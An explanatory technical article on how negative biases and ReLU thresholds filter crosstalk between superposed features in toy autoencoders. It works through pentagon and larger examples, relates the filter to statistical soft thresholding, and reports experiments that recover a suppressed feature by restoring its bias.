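# Negative biases and ReLU thresholds as filters against crosstalk between superposed features

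## What is crosstalk between features that share dimensions?

A neural network can store more pieces of information about an input than it has dimensions, but reading out one piece then also picks up faint traces of the others. This interference is called crosstalk. A network can suppress the traces by subtracting a small constant from every readout and replacing any negative result with zero. How well this works depends on how large the traces are, which depends on the geometry of how the pieces are stored.

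A layer with d neurons produces d numbers for each input, and these numbers place the input at a point in a d-dimensional *activation space*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, mention floppy ears in pictures and, in text, words that refer to Martin Luther King. On any given input a feature has a strength, its *activation*, which is zero when the property is absent. When several features are present, their directions add up, each scaled by its activation:

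h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here h is the layer's output, xᵢ is the activation of feature i, and wᵢ is its direction. A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that real networks work this way, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists exceptions, such as quantities that vary along a curve and concepts that span several dimensions.

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network has n features and n is larger than d, it must either drop some features or let their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. When d is large, the overlaps can be small, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Superposition still cannot preserve arbitrary inputs, since a linear map from n numbers to d numbers always sends some different inputs to the same point.

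Features can still share dimensions if they are *sparse*, meaning that few are active on any one input. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They place red, green and blue in a plane, 120° apart. Equal amounts of the three cancel, so a dark red (one third red, nothing else) has the same position as a medium salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If each colour can mix at most two primaries, every point stands for one colour. In their general picture, there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

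### The toy autoencoder

Most of what researchers know about crosstalk comes from one very small autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues introduced. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrower layer. The input x is a list of n feature activations, which the experimenters generate themselves, so they know every feature's true value. Each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a small p makes the data sparse. Elhage and colleagues note that the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice; an exponential or a power law would have been just as natural.

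The network multiplies x by a matrix W with d rows and n columns. The columns are the feature directions, so the product Wx is the vector h above. To get back to n numbers, it multiplies h by the same matrix transposed, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each feature direction, which gives one number per feature, called the feature's *score*. The constants b are the *biases*, one per feature. The *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x′ and x, summed over the features, optionally giving more weight to more important features.

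Using W twice gives each feature a single direction for both writing it into h and reading it out, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. Later studies sometimes relax this choice. For example, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) train separate matrices for the two steps in *The Persian Rug*.

This design doesn't force the network into superposition. Elhage and colleagues gave it five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, and varied only the sparsity. On dense data, the network learned perpendicular directions for the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU keeps only the d most important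 features, no matter how sparse the data is.

### One score, two parts

Writing out the dot product of wᵢ with h gives

score of feature i = a·xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·xⱼ

The first term is the signal. Its factor a, the *gain*, is the squared length of wᵢ, so the feature's activation passes through unchanged when wᵢ has length 1. The second term is the *crosstalk*, the sum of the other features' contributions, which many papers call interference. Each contribution is the product of an overlap, which is fixed by the network's weights, and an activation, which changes from input to input. A feature contributes nothing if it is absent or if its direction is perpendicular to wᵢ. Otherwise it raises or lowers the score, depending on the sign of the overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, and Shi and colleagues both use this split, with different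 notation.

For n feature directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of different features, come to at least n(n − d)/d. Rearranging the directions can change how the overlap is spread across pairs and which sign it has, but it cannot bring the sum below this bound.

The sign of the crosstalk matters a lot because a ReLU sets negative scores to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Take two features that share a single dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first is active, at strength 1, the scores are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the reconstruction is perfect. It fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. Shi and colleagues analyze this case for features that are either 0 or 1. If each is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p², and the share of each feature's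 variance that the ReLU readout explains approaches 100% as p shrinks. The best linear readout explains half of the variance at every level of sparsity. Three directions at 120° to each other work just as well as the opposite pair, since every overlap is −½ and a single active feature therefore gives the other two negative scores, which the ReLU sets to 0.

In the linear network, a score of −1 for an absent feature is as bad an error as a score of +1, which is why superposition never helps there. With a ReLU, negative crosstalk on an absent feature causes no error.

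### Five features in a plane

Positive crosstalk is the harder case, and the simplest arrangement that produces it is a pentagon, in which five feature directions of length 1 lie 72° apart in two dimensions. If all biases are zero and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, each feature's score is the cosine of the angle between its direction and w₁.

| Feature | Angle to w₁ | Score | After the ReLU | Correct value |
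|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the two negative scores, which are also the two largest pieces of crosstalk, and this cuts the squared error on this input from 1.5 to 0.19. It leaves two *false positives*, nonzero outputs for features that are absent, each of size 0.309. Because these scores are positive, the ReLU can't remove them without a negative bias.

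No arrangement of five features in two dimensions avoids positive crosstalk. Five directions divide the circle into five angles, at least one of which must be 72° or less, so some pair overlaps by at least 0.309. More generally, at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have no positive overlap between any two of them, so a network that stores more than two features per dimension has positive crosstalk somewhere. Shi and colleagues put the pentagon's total squared overlap at 7.5, which is the lowest possible for five directions in two dimensions.

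When two features are active, crosstalk also changes the scores of the active features. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1. Their overlap is negative, so each one's score drops from 1 to 0.191. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, receives 0.309 from each and scores 0.618, higher than either active feature. No readout can correct this, because the sum of w₁ and w₃ is the same point that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.618.

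Such collisions are tolerable because they are rare. If each of the five features is active with probability 0.1, independently of the others, then 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have exactly one, and only 8% have two or more. Most inputs with any active feature therefore have only one.

### Crosstalk from many features

A layer of a large network may have thousands of dimensions and many more features than dimensions, with dozens of features active at once. We can't trace each overlap there as we can in the pentagon, but the statistics of the overlaps are simple.

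Suppose that the directions are random and of length 1. The overlap of wⱼ with wᵢ is then the component of a random unit vector along a fixed axis. The squares of the d components of a unit vector sum to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical overlap therefore has size 1/√d, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. Now let k other features be active at strength 1. The crosstalk in score i is a sum of k such overlaps, and since their signs are random they partly cancel. Their variances add, to k/d, and the typical size of the crosstalk is

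√(k/d)

With d = 1,000 and ten active features, the typical crosstalk is 0.1, a tenth of the signal of a feature at full strength. With forty active features, it doubles to 0.2. If none of the overlaps cancelled, forty of typical size would add up to about 1.26, which is larger than the signal. This is possible for an unlucky combination of features but very improbable for a random one.

For activations other than 1, the variance is also multiplied by their mean square. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, write the variance as the product of the number of active features, the mean square of their activations and the mean squared overlap. For the uniformly distributed activations of the original toy model, the mean square is 1/3, which reduces the estimate to √(k/3d).

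When the number of features n is much larger than the number of dimensions d, trained directions can't overlap much less on average than random ones. The lower bound on mean squared overlap is (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which approaches 1/d, the value for random directions. Typical crosstalk therefore depends on how many features are active and barely on how many are stored. A feature's largest overlap with any other grows slowly with n. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic features, gives it as roughly √(ln n / d) for random directions.

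All this treats crosstalk as random noise, although the same input always produces the same crosstalk. Cowsik and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the output for feature i depends only on the sum of signal and crosstalk, and that sum alone doesn't determine how much came from each. Because the ReLU works on each score separately, a complicated but deterministic sum affects it in the same way as a random disturbance. A decoder that worked on all the scores jointly could do better, because it could search for a small set of active features that explains them all.

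This pseudo-noise is close to normally distributed, following the bell curve that sums of many small independent terms tend to follow. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for directions with normally distributed random components and a given length of h, the scores of absent features are independent normal draws centred on zero. Their common spread is very nearly √(k/d) when d is large. The scores of active features at strength 1 centre on 1, with nearly the same spread.

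Whether crosstalk follows a bell curve in trained models has to be tested, because trained weights are not random draws. Cowsik and colleagues trained toy autoencoders with up to 8,192 features and checked whether a handful of large overlaps dominated any feature's crosstalk. This dominance weakened as the number of features grew, which is the condition under which the sum tends to a normal distribution. In one of their smaller models, with 512 features active 4.5% of the time, the gains were all close to 1.29 and the overlaps scattered around zero with no visible pattern. The pentagon has too few features to produce a bell curve. With one feature active at strength 1, its crosstalk takes only two values, 0.309 and −0.809.

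The estimate also assumes that features activate independently, which they don't in real text. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. The autoencoder gave words that tend to occur together directions with positive overlaps. "December" therefore raises the score of "Christmas" mostly in passages that contain "Christmas", so this crosstalk adds to the signal. Where features are sparse and only weakly correlated, the researchers treat crosstalk as unstructured noise, as √(k/d) assumes.

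## How does a negative bias remove crosstalk?

A ReLU alone leaves positive crosstalk in place, which is about half of all crosstalk if the overlaps are random. A negative bias b, added to each score before the ReLU, raises the cut-off from zero to θ = −b, called the *threshold*. Any score up to θ gives an output of zero, and a higher score gives the score minus θ. Since most crosstalk is small and the signal of a strongly active feature is large, a threshold between the two sizes gives zero output for most absent features and lets the strong ones through. The outputs that remain are too small by θ, but a larger gain can make up for that.

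Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate these steps with two features, plotting their two outputs as the coordinates of a point. If only the first feature is active, the correct answer is (1, 0), but crosstalk moves the point to within a small disk around it. The bias shifts the whole disk left and down until it lies below the horizontal axis. The ReLU then lifts every point in the disk straight up onto the axis, which makes the second output exactly zero. The first output is now somewhat below 1, and stretching the axis brings it back toward 1.

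### Filtering the pentagon

In the pentagon with feature 1 active at strength 1, the two neighbouring features each score 0.309. A bias of −0.309 on every feature is just enough to bring both scores to zero.

| Feature | Score | After the bias | After the ReLU | After scaling by 1.447 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 | 0 |

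Scaling by 1/0.691 restores the active output to 1 and leaves the zeros unchanged. The squared error on this input falls from 0.191 without a bias to 0.095 with the bias alone, and to 0 with both the bias and the scaling.

The network needs no extra step for the scaling. For any positive c, c·ReLU(z) equals ReLU(cz), so the factor can move inside the ReLU and into the weights and biases. In the pentagon, each direction becomes longer by a factor of √1.447, or about 1.203. This raises the gain from 1 to 1.447, and the bias becomes −0.447. If feature 1 is the only active feature and has strength x, its output is

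max(0, 1.447x − 0.447)

This returns 1 at x = 1, less than x for weaker activations, and 0 below x = 0.309. The neighbours now score 0.447x, which never exceeds the threshold of 0.447, so a single active feature causes no false positives at any strength. Averaged over strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the filter halves the squared error, from 0.064 to 0.032. The improvement is smaller than at full strength because the filter distorts weak activations.

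### Why crosstalk below the threshold costs nothing

Elhage and colleagues split the training loss by the number of active features. As features become sparser, inputs with no active feature or just one come to dominate it. On an empty input every score is zero and each feature outputs ReLU(b), so a positive bias causes an error there and a negative bias does not. For inputs with one active feature at strength 1, and with all features equally important, the errors add up to

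Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(aᵢ + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where aᵢ is the gain of feature i. The left-hand sum is the error on the active features themselves, and the right-hand sum is the error from false positives. A term on the right is exactly zero whenever the overlap is no larger than feature j's threshold. With a threshold of 0.309, an overlap of 0.3 therefore costs exactly as much as one of −0.8, namely nothing. Training also has no reason to reduce such an overlap further, since the error stays at zero when the overlap changes slightly.

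The bias also lowers the active output, shown on the left. A larger gain compensates, but if it comes from longer directions, the overlaps grow too, and the threshold has to grow with them. This is why the pentagon's threshold rose from 0.309 to 0.447 along with the gain. Cowsik and colleagues likewise note that a feature with a larger gain needs a proportionally larger bias in their trained autoencoders.

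This accounting holds when one feature is active, but the filter does much less when two are. When features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both active, each scores 0.191, while the absent feature 2 scores 0.618. The threshold of 0.309 sets both present features to zero, and the scaled network outputs 0.447 for feature 2. A milder bias wouldn't help, because feature 1 scores 0.191 on this input, where it is present, but 0.309 when it is absent and feature 2 is active alone at full strength. *Hidden, not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) points out that changing a bias moves the cut-off but cannot change the order of the scores.

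Crosstalk between features that are both present can also push their outputs too high. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each has a score of 1.309 and a filtered output of 1.447. The threshold subtracts the same amount from every score that passes, regardless of how much crosstalk it contains, and the larger gain then amplifies that crosstalk along with the signal.

### Fifty features in 25 dimensions

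In the pentagon, usually only one feature is active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also plot an example in which 50 features share 25 dimensions and six of the features are active at strength 1. Every pair of feature directions overlaps by either 1/7 or −1/7. The 50 directions sum to zero, so each feature has a positive overlap with 21 others and a negative overlap with 28.

The crosstalk on an absent feature is then a sum of six terms, each 1/7 or −1/7, so it can't exceed 6/7. With θ = 6/7, every absent feature has an output of zero, whichever six features are active. On the input in the plot, all six active features score above 6/7, so exactly those six have nonzero outputs.

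The sizes of the active features' outputs are less accurate. An active feature scores 1 plus five terms of 1/7 or −1/7, so the only possible scores above the threshold are 8/7, 10/7 and 12/7. Subtracting 6/7 leaves 2/7, 4/7 or 6/7, all below the correct value of 1. The final step in the example multiplies these by 7/3, giving 2/3, 4/3 and 2. No single factor could make all three correct, because they differ by the crosstalk that each active feature received from the other five.

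The input is also favourable. An active feature passes the threshold only if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive, and in a random set of six, only about two are positive on average. By the researchers' theorem, no choice of biases makes these directions work for every possible set of more than three active features. The threshold of 6/7 is high because it is set to block the largest crosstalk that six features can produce. Typical crosstalk is about 0.35, so a lower threshold would lose fewer active features but let a few false positives through.

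### Three jobs for one number

Besides silencing small crosstalk, a bias can cancel the average crosstalk or supply a value for a feature that the network doesn't represent. Each feature has just one bias, so the learned value may be a compromise among these uses.

If a network gives a feature no direction, the feature's score is always zero and its output is ReLU(b) on every input. The constant with the smallest squared error is the feature's average activation, so the best bias equals that average, which is positive. In the toy data it is p/2. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies the limiting case in which exactly one of the n features is active on each input, and obtains a best bias of 1/(2n), which is p/2 with p = 1/n.

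With this bias, which supplies the feature's average, the remaining error is the feature's variance. Guo and colleagues use this variance as the error from leaving a feature out. For the toy data it is p/3 − p²/4, compared with p/3 if the output is always zero, so the bias removes a fraction 3p/4 of the error. This fraction shrinks as the data gets sparser, from 75% for a feature that is always active to 7.5% at p = 0.1 and less than 1% at p = 0.01.

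For features that do have a direction, the bias can cancel average crosstalk. Activations in the toy model are never negative. If all features have the same average activation, the average crosstalk on a feature is that average times the sum of its overlaps with the other features. In the pentagon, the overlaps are 0.309 twice and −0.809 twice, which sum to −1, so the average crosstalk is negative and cancelling it takes a positive correction. Cowsik and colleagues use the bias to cancel this average, then treat the remaining crosstalk as noise centred on zero.

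A formula from Ivanitskiy and colleagues has separate terms for this correction and for the threshold. For features that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, they set

bᵢ = −aᵢ/2 − p·Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢ·wⱼ

The right-hand term is the negative of the average crosstalk, so adding it cancels that average. After this correction, an absent feature scores 0 on average and a present feature scores the gain, and the left-hand term places the cut-off halfway between the two. If all directions have length 1 and sum to zero, the formula reduces to b = −½ + p. For the 50 features above, with six active on average, p is 0.12 and b is −0.38. The resulting threshold of 0.38 is less than half of 6/7 because the formula is for random sets of active features, not the worst possible set.

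Once the average is gone, the threshold has to deal with the fluctuations around it. With ten active features in 1,000 dimensions, typical crosstalk is 0.1. If the network stores 10,000 features and the crosstalk follows a bell curve, the number of false positives falls steeply as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Expected false positives |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 5,000 |
| 0.2 | about 230 |
| 0.3 | about 13 |
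| 0.4 | about 0.3 |

A typical feature at full strength scores near 1, well above the threshold of 0.3. In this example, the filter can silence almost every absent feature and still detect those that are strongly present.

When data is sparse, absent features far outnumber present ones, and Cowsik and colleagues identify them as the main source of error unless the network filters out their crosstalk. They say the network can do this by making the bias more negative or by reducing the gain, which scales down the crosstalk and the signal together. Either method distorts an activation x into ax + b, so the network does best when the crosstalk is small to begin with.

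Their trained model with 512 features had biases close to −0.18 and gains close to 1.29. Without crosstalk, the ReLU's input for a feature of value x is 1.29x − 0.18, so the output is zero up to x = 0.14, equals x at 0.62, and reaches 1.11 at x = 1. This filter is much weaker than the one that sets the outputs of neighbouring features in the pentagon to zero.

### When learned biases turn negative

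If a negative bias serves to remove positive crosstalk, trained networks should have negative biases when, and only when, their features overlap positively. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained autoencoders with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 30% less important than the one before.

On dense data, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and biases of zero. It gave each of the other fifteen no direction and a positive bias equal to the feature's expected value. As the features became sparser, the network began to store them in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones. At high sparsity it stored all 20 features in superposition, and positive crosstalk and negative biases appeared together. Models with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

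The order makes sense, since neither perpendicular features nor opposite pairs produce the positive crosstalk that a negative bias removes.

Chen and colleagues make the comparison exact for two dimensions and one active feature per input. For several regular polygons, they calculate the direction length and bias that small changes cannot improve. The gains below are the squares of these lengths. The crosstalk from a neighbour at full strength is the gain times the cosine of the angle between neighbouring directions.

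| Arrangement | Gain | Bias | Crosstalk from a neighbour | Left after the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (4 features) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pentagon (5 features) | 1.370 | −0.282 | 0.423 | 0.141 |
| Hexagon (6 features) | 1.744 | −0.618 | 0.872 | 0.254 |

The square consists of two opposite pairs of features at right angles, so it has no positive overlaps, and its bias is zero. With five and then six features, the neighbours are closer together, and the bias becomes more negative as their crosstalk grows.

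The bias doesn't remove all of the crosstalk in either the pentagon or the hexagon. In the pentagon, the neighbouring features output zero until the active feature reaches a strength of about two thirds, and above that they produce small false positives. In return, the active feature starts to register at a strength of 0.21, compared with 0.31 in the pentagon whose neighbours always output zero, and the average squared error is half as large, at 0.016.

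In much larger models, the biases still differ between represented and unrepresented features. Guo and colleagues trained autoencoders with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. In the narrower networks, only some of the features had directions of appreciable length, and the biases split into the same two groups, with nearly equal values within each. In networks wide enough to represent every feature, all the biases were nearly equal.

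However, a negative bias does not always filter crosstalk. If a feature has no direction and a negative bias, its output is zero on every input. Changing the bias slightly makes no difference, so training can leave it at any negative value. In a case with six features, five of which form a pentagon, Chen and colleagues give an error of 0.0687 when the sixth has such a bias and 0.0618 when its bias is 1/12, its average activation. The other five biases are also negative but do filter crosstalk, so telling the two cases apart requires the weights as well, which show whether the feature has a direction and whether other features overlap with it positively.

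## What happens to genuine activations near or below the threshold?

A weak but genuine activation can have the same score as crosstalk, and equal scores give equal outputs. A threshold high enough to silence the crosstalk therefore also silences some features that are present (the *cut-off*) and changes the outputs of the features that pass (*shrinkage*).

### Reading both off the pentagon

When the pentagon's bias and gain keep the neighbouring features' outputs at zero, a single active feature of strength x has the output max(0, 1.447x − 0.447).

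| Activation | Output | Amount lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The cut-off is at 0.309. The output rises continuously from zero at that point, so activations slightly above it produce only small outputs. For example, 0.35 becomes 0.06.

Shrinkage is reversible in principle, because different activations above the cut-off still produce different outputs, in the same order. A later layer could therefore work back from 0.28 to 0.5. But every activation from 0 to 0.309 produces an output of zero, so the original value can't be recovered from that output.

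If activation strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 31% of active cases fall below the cut-off. These cases contribute 0.010 to the average squared error of 0.032. Most of the error, the other 0.022, comes from shrinkage of the activations above the cut-off.

Without the larger gain, shrinkage would add far more error. With directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.309, every activation that passes the threshold loses 0.309, whatever its size. The average squared error is then 0.076, which is worse than the 0.064 with no bias.

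A larger gain corrects the output at only one strength. With gain a and threshold θ, a feature that receives no crosstalk has an output of zero up to x = θ/a. The output is exactly right at x = θ/(a − 1), too small between those two points, and too large above the second. The biases and gains already given for four models imply the following:

| Model | Zero up to | Exact at | Output at full strength |
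|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon with silent neighbours | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues' pentagon | 0.21 | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| Chen and colleagues' hexagon | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| Cowsik and colleagues' 512 features | 0.14 | 0.62 | 1.11 |

In the last three, training or calculation settled on a compromise that shrinks moderate activations and slightly inflates the strongest ones.

### Crosstalk blurs the cut-off

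So far the active feature has received no crosstalk of its own. In a larger network it usually does, and then the cut-off is no longer a sharp line. Take a feature of strength x in 1,000 dimensions while ten others are active at strength 1. Its score is x plus crosstalk with a typical size of 0.1. If the crosstalk follows a bell curve, the gain is 1 and the threshold is 0.3, the results are:

| Activation | Chance of passing | Average output |
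|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.20 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 0.70 |

An activation of 0.2 occasionally passes the threshold because positive crosstalk adds to it, and one of 0.4 sometimes fails to pass because negative crosstalk reduces it. Whether a given activation is detected can therefore depend on which other features are present in the input. Detection is close to certain only when the activation exceeds the threshold by at least twice the typical crosstalk.

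Shrinkage is barely affected. From 0.5 upward, the average output is the activation minus 0.3, as it would be with no crosstalk.

### A one-sided soft threshold

Statisticians had studied this operation long before anyone applied it to superposition. Their version, the *soft threshold*, sets every number between −θ and θ to zero and moves every other number toward zero by θ. A ReLU with bias −θ turns a score s into ReLU(s − θ), which matches the soft threshold for every score of −θ or above. Below −θ, the soft threshold returns the negative number s + θ, while the ReLU returns 0. The toy model loses nothing from this difference, because its activations are never negative and a negative output would always be wrong.

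The two-sided version is the difference of two ReLUs, ReLU(s − θ) − ReLU(−s − θ). Elhage and colleagues use a similar pair, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), to compute an absolute value.

In 1992 David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed soft thresholding as a way to recover a function from noisy measurements, as Donoho explains in *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*. Their method converts the measurements into wavelet coefficients, applies a soft threshold to each one, and converts the result back. The coefficients give the strength of short wave-like patterns at different places and scales. Many ordinary functions have only a few large coefficients, while noise spreads over all of them. Sparse features with crosstalk pose much the same problem, since a few large values are mixed with many small disturbances.

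### Why subtract anything from a score that passes?

Donoho gives a reason for subtracting the threshold from scores that pass it, rather than leaving them unchanged. He considers noise that can take any value up to a known limit δ, which here means that crosstalk can change a score by at most δ in either direction.

A score s could then come from any activation between s − δ and s + δ. An output that never exceeds the true activation can therefore be at most s − δ, or zero if s − δ is negative. This maximum is ReLU(s − δ). Donoho proves a corresponding result for the two-sided soft threshold, which has the smallest worst-case error among all rules whose estimates never exceed the truth in size.

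Subtracting the threshold from scores that pass it increases the worst-case error for strong activations. Without the subtraction, a passing score is off by at most δ. With it, the score can be too low by up to 2δ, because crosstalk may already have lowered it by δ. For a weak activation x, the error is at most x, reached when the activation is missed. Donoho's bound on the error combines the two cases as the smaller of x and 2δ.

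In the example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, the threshold equalled the largest possible crosstalk, so the filter kept every active output below the true value of 1. The final scaling then pushed some of these outputs above 1.

Crosstalk that follows a bell curve has no fixed limit, but there is a level that it very rarely exceeds. For n independent normal disturbances of typical size σ, Donoho uses

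θ = σ√(2 ln n)

The probability that all n disturbances stay below this level approaches 1 as n grows. For 10,000 features and typical crosstalk of 0.1, this level is 0.43. With the threshold set there, a feature with an activation of 0.43 would have only an even chance of registering.

Subtracting the threshold also makes false positives smaller. With a threshold of 0.3 and typical crosstalk of 0.1, false positives score about 0.33 on average, but their outputs average about 0.03.

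### Why the error does not average out

Once the network has cancelled the average crosstalk, the remaining crosstalk is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the scores of a feature at strength 1 average 1 over many inputs. Subtracting 0.3 from each score lowers the average output to 0.7, and averaging over more inputs doesn't correct the error. Statisticians call this kind of systematic error a bias, which is different from the constant b that is called a bias in a network.

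For a strongly active feature, the downward shift from the threshold can cause more error than the crosstalk. With typical crosstalk of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.3, crosstalk adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the average squared error at full strength, and the shift adds 0.3² = 0.09. The shift therefore causes 90% of the error on that feature, unless a larger gain compensates.

Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, trace the shift to a penalty. Suppose we choose an output u, zero or positive, that minimizes

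½(s − u)² + θu

The left-hand term increases as u moves away from the score s, and the right-hand term adds θ for each unit of output. If the best u is positive, the slope of the expression is zero there, so u − s + θ = 0 and u = s − θ. If s is below θ, any positive u makes the expression larger than it is at zero, so the best choice is u = 0. The result is again ReLU(s − θ). Because the penalty per unit is the same for large and small outputs, it lowers all of them by the same amount.

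Fan and Li want an estimate to set small values to zero, to change continuously with the data, and to be nearly free of systematic error when the true value is large. A soft threshold meets the first two conditions but not the last. A hard threshold meets the last because it leaves scores above the cut-off unchanged, but its output jumps at the cut-off.

### Is a clipped feature gone from the network?

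The ReLU in the toy autoencoder acts on the scores, after the network has formed the vector h. If feature i is weakly active and its output is zero, h still contains xᵢwᵢ, so another readout of h with a lower threshold could detect the feature.

If the ReLU acted on h itself, it would instead remove information before any readout could use it. Elhage and colleagues trained such a model and found that it learned to avoid clipping where possible. When the hidden layer had biases, they all became positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU passes its input unchanged. Without biases, a network with enough features achieved the same effect by averaging over many of them.

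Samanta and colleagues tested whether a clipped feature remains in h by silencing one feature's output and then trying to bring it back. Their autoencoders have 16 features and four dimensions. Each feature is present with probability 0.1, at a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder matrix writes features into h, and a separate decoder matrix reads them out. In the main experiment, they gave two features, A and B, opposite directions and kept the encoder fixed. They trained the decoder and the biases to reconstruct the input, then trained them further with a penalty on any output for B. They repeated this with 100 models.

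The researchers silenced B on purpose, so the experiment can show what clipping hides but not how often ordinary training hides a feature. Silencing B is also more extreme than the usual filtering, which clips a feature only when it is weak.

They measured detection with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random input containing B has a higher output for B than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so shrinkage alone doesn't change it.

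The penalty weighed 16 times as much as B's reconstruction error, which remained in the loss. For a true activation t, the output y that minimizes (y − t)² + 16y² is t/17, so simply dividing B's original output by 17 would have been an ideal solution for this decoder. When the researchers applied this division directly in a separate group of 30 models with the same geometry, the AUROC stayed at 0.853. Training instead pushed most outputs below the cut-off, and the AUROC fell to 0.504.

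One reason training can get stuck there is that a ReLU gives no gradient when its input is negative. If B's output is zero on every input, its loss no longer indicates how to change its weights or bias, even though a small constant output would be better than none. (Momentum left over from earlier steps can still move them for a while.)

Repeating the experiment with GELU, a smooth function shaped like a ReLU but without its flat stretch at exactly zero, supports the view that clipping caused the damage. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the outputs largely kept their order, so the AUROC barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851.

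### Restoring one bias

Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and reset only B's bias to a value saved before the suppression. The average AUROC across the 100 models rose from 0.505 to 0.815, because the useful signal had still been present in B's score, below the cut-off.

They also used separate inputs without B to set each model's detection level, aiming for 1% false positives. With the restored bias, the models detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it, with an actual false positive rate of 1.09%. About 100 of every 1,000 inputs contain B, so a typical model would detect about 36 of those and raise about ten false alarms.

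The group of 30 models shows how much of the suppression was due to the bias:

| Change to B's readout | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.853 |
| After suppression | 0.504 |
| Weights restored | 0.557 |
| Bias restored | 0.820 |
| Both restored | 0.853 |

Restoring the bias alone brought back most of the detection, while restoring the weights alone brought back very little. Restoring both was uninformative because it had to return the original result, since the encoder was fixed and B's readout was then the same as before.

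Restoring the bias also worked when A and B were not directly opposed. At 14 other angles, down to perpendicular, it gave an average AUROC between 0.81 and 0.82. It worked less well in 30 models that had learned their own encoders before suppression. Their AUROC was 0.795 at the start, 0.540 after suppression and 0.658 with the bias restored. Restoring only the weights did slightly better, at 0.705, so the threshold was only part of what hid B in those models.

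In another attempt, the researchers replaced B's ReLU with an absolute value instead of restoring the bias, so negative scores became positive outputs. This raised B's output but did not recover the feature, because the increase was mostly on the wrong inputs. A points away from B, so an active A makes B's score more negative, and the absolute value turns that into a large output for B. The AUROC fell to 0.159, far worse than chance. Even the empty input gave an average output of 0.766.

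### What a bias cannot restore

A bias cannot reorder the scores, so perfect detection is possible only if every input with B scores higher than every input without it. Crosstalk from the other features prevents this. With the bias restored, the AUROC for distinguishing inputs containing only B from inputs containing only A was 0.946. It dropped to 0.840 when the researchers added the other features as background.

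The recovered strengths were also inaccurate. On inputs with B, the average squared error was 0.397 after suppression and 0.223 with the bias restored. An average squared error of 0.223 means a typical error of about 0.47, for activations that range from 0.2 to 1. Much of this error was present before suppression, when the average squared error in the group of 30 was already 0.141.

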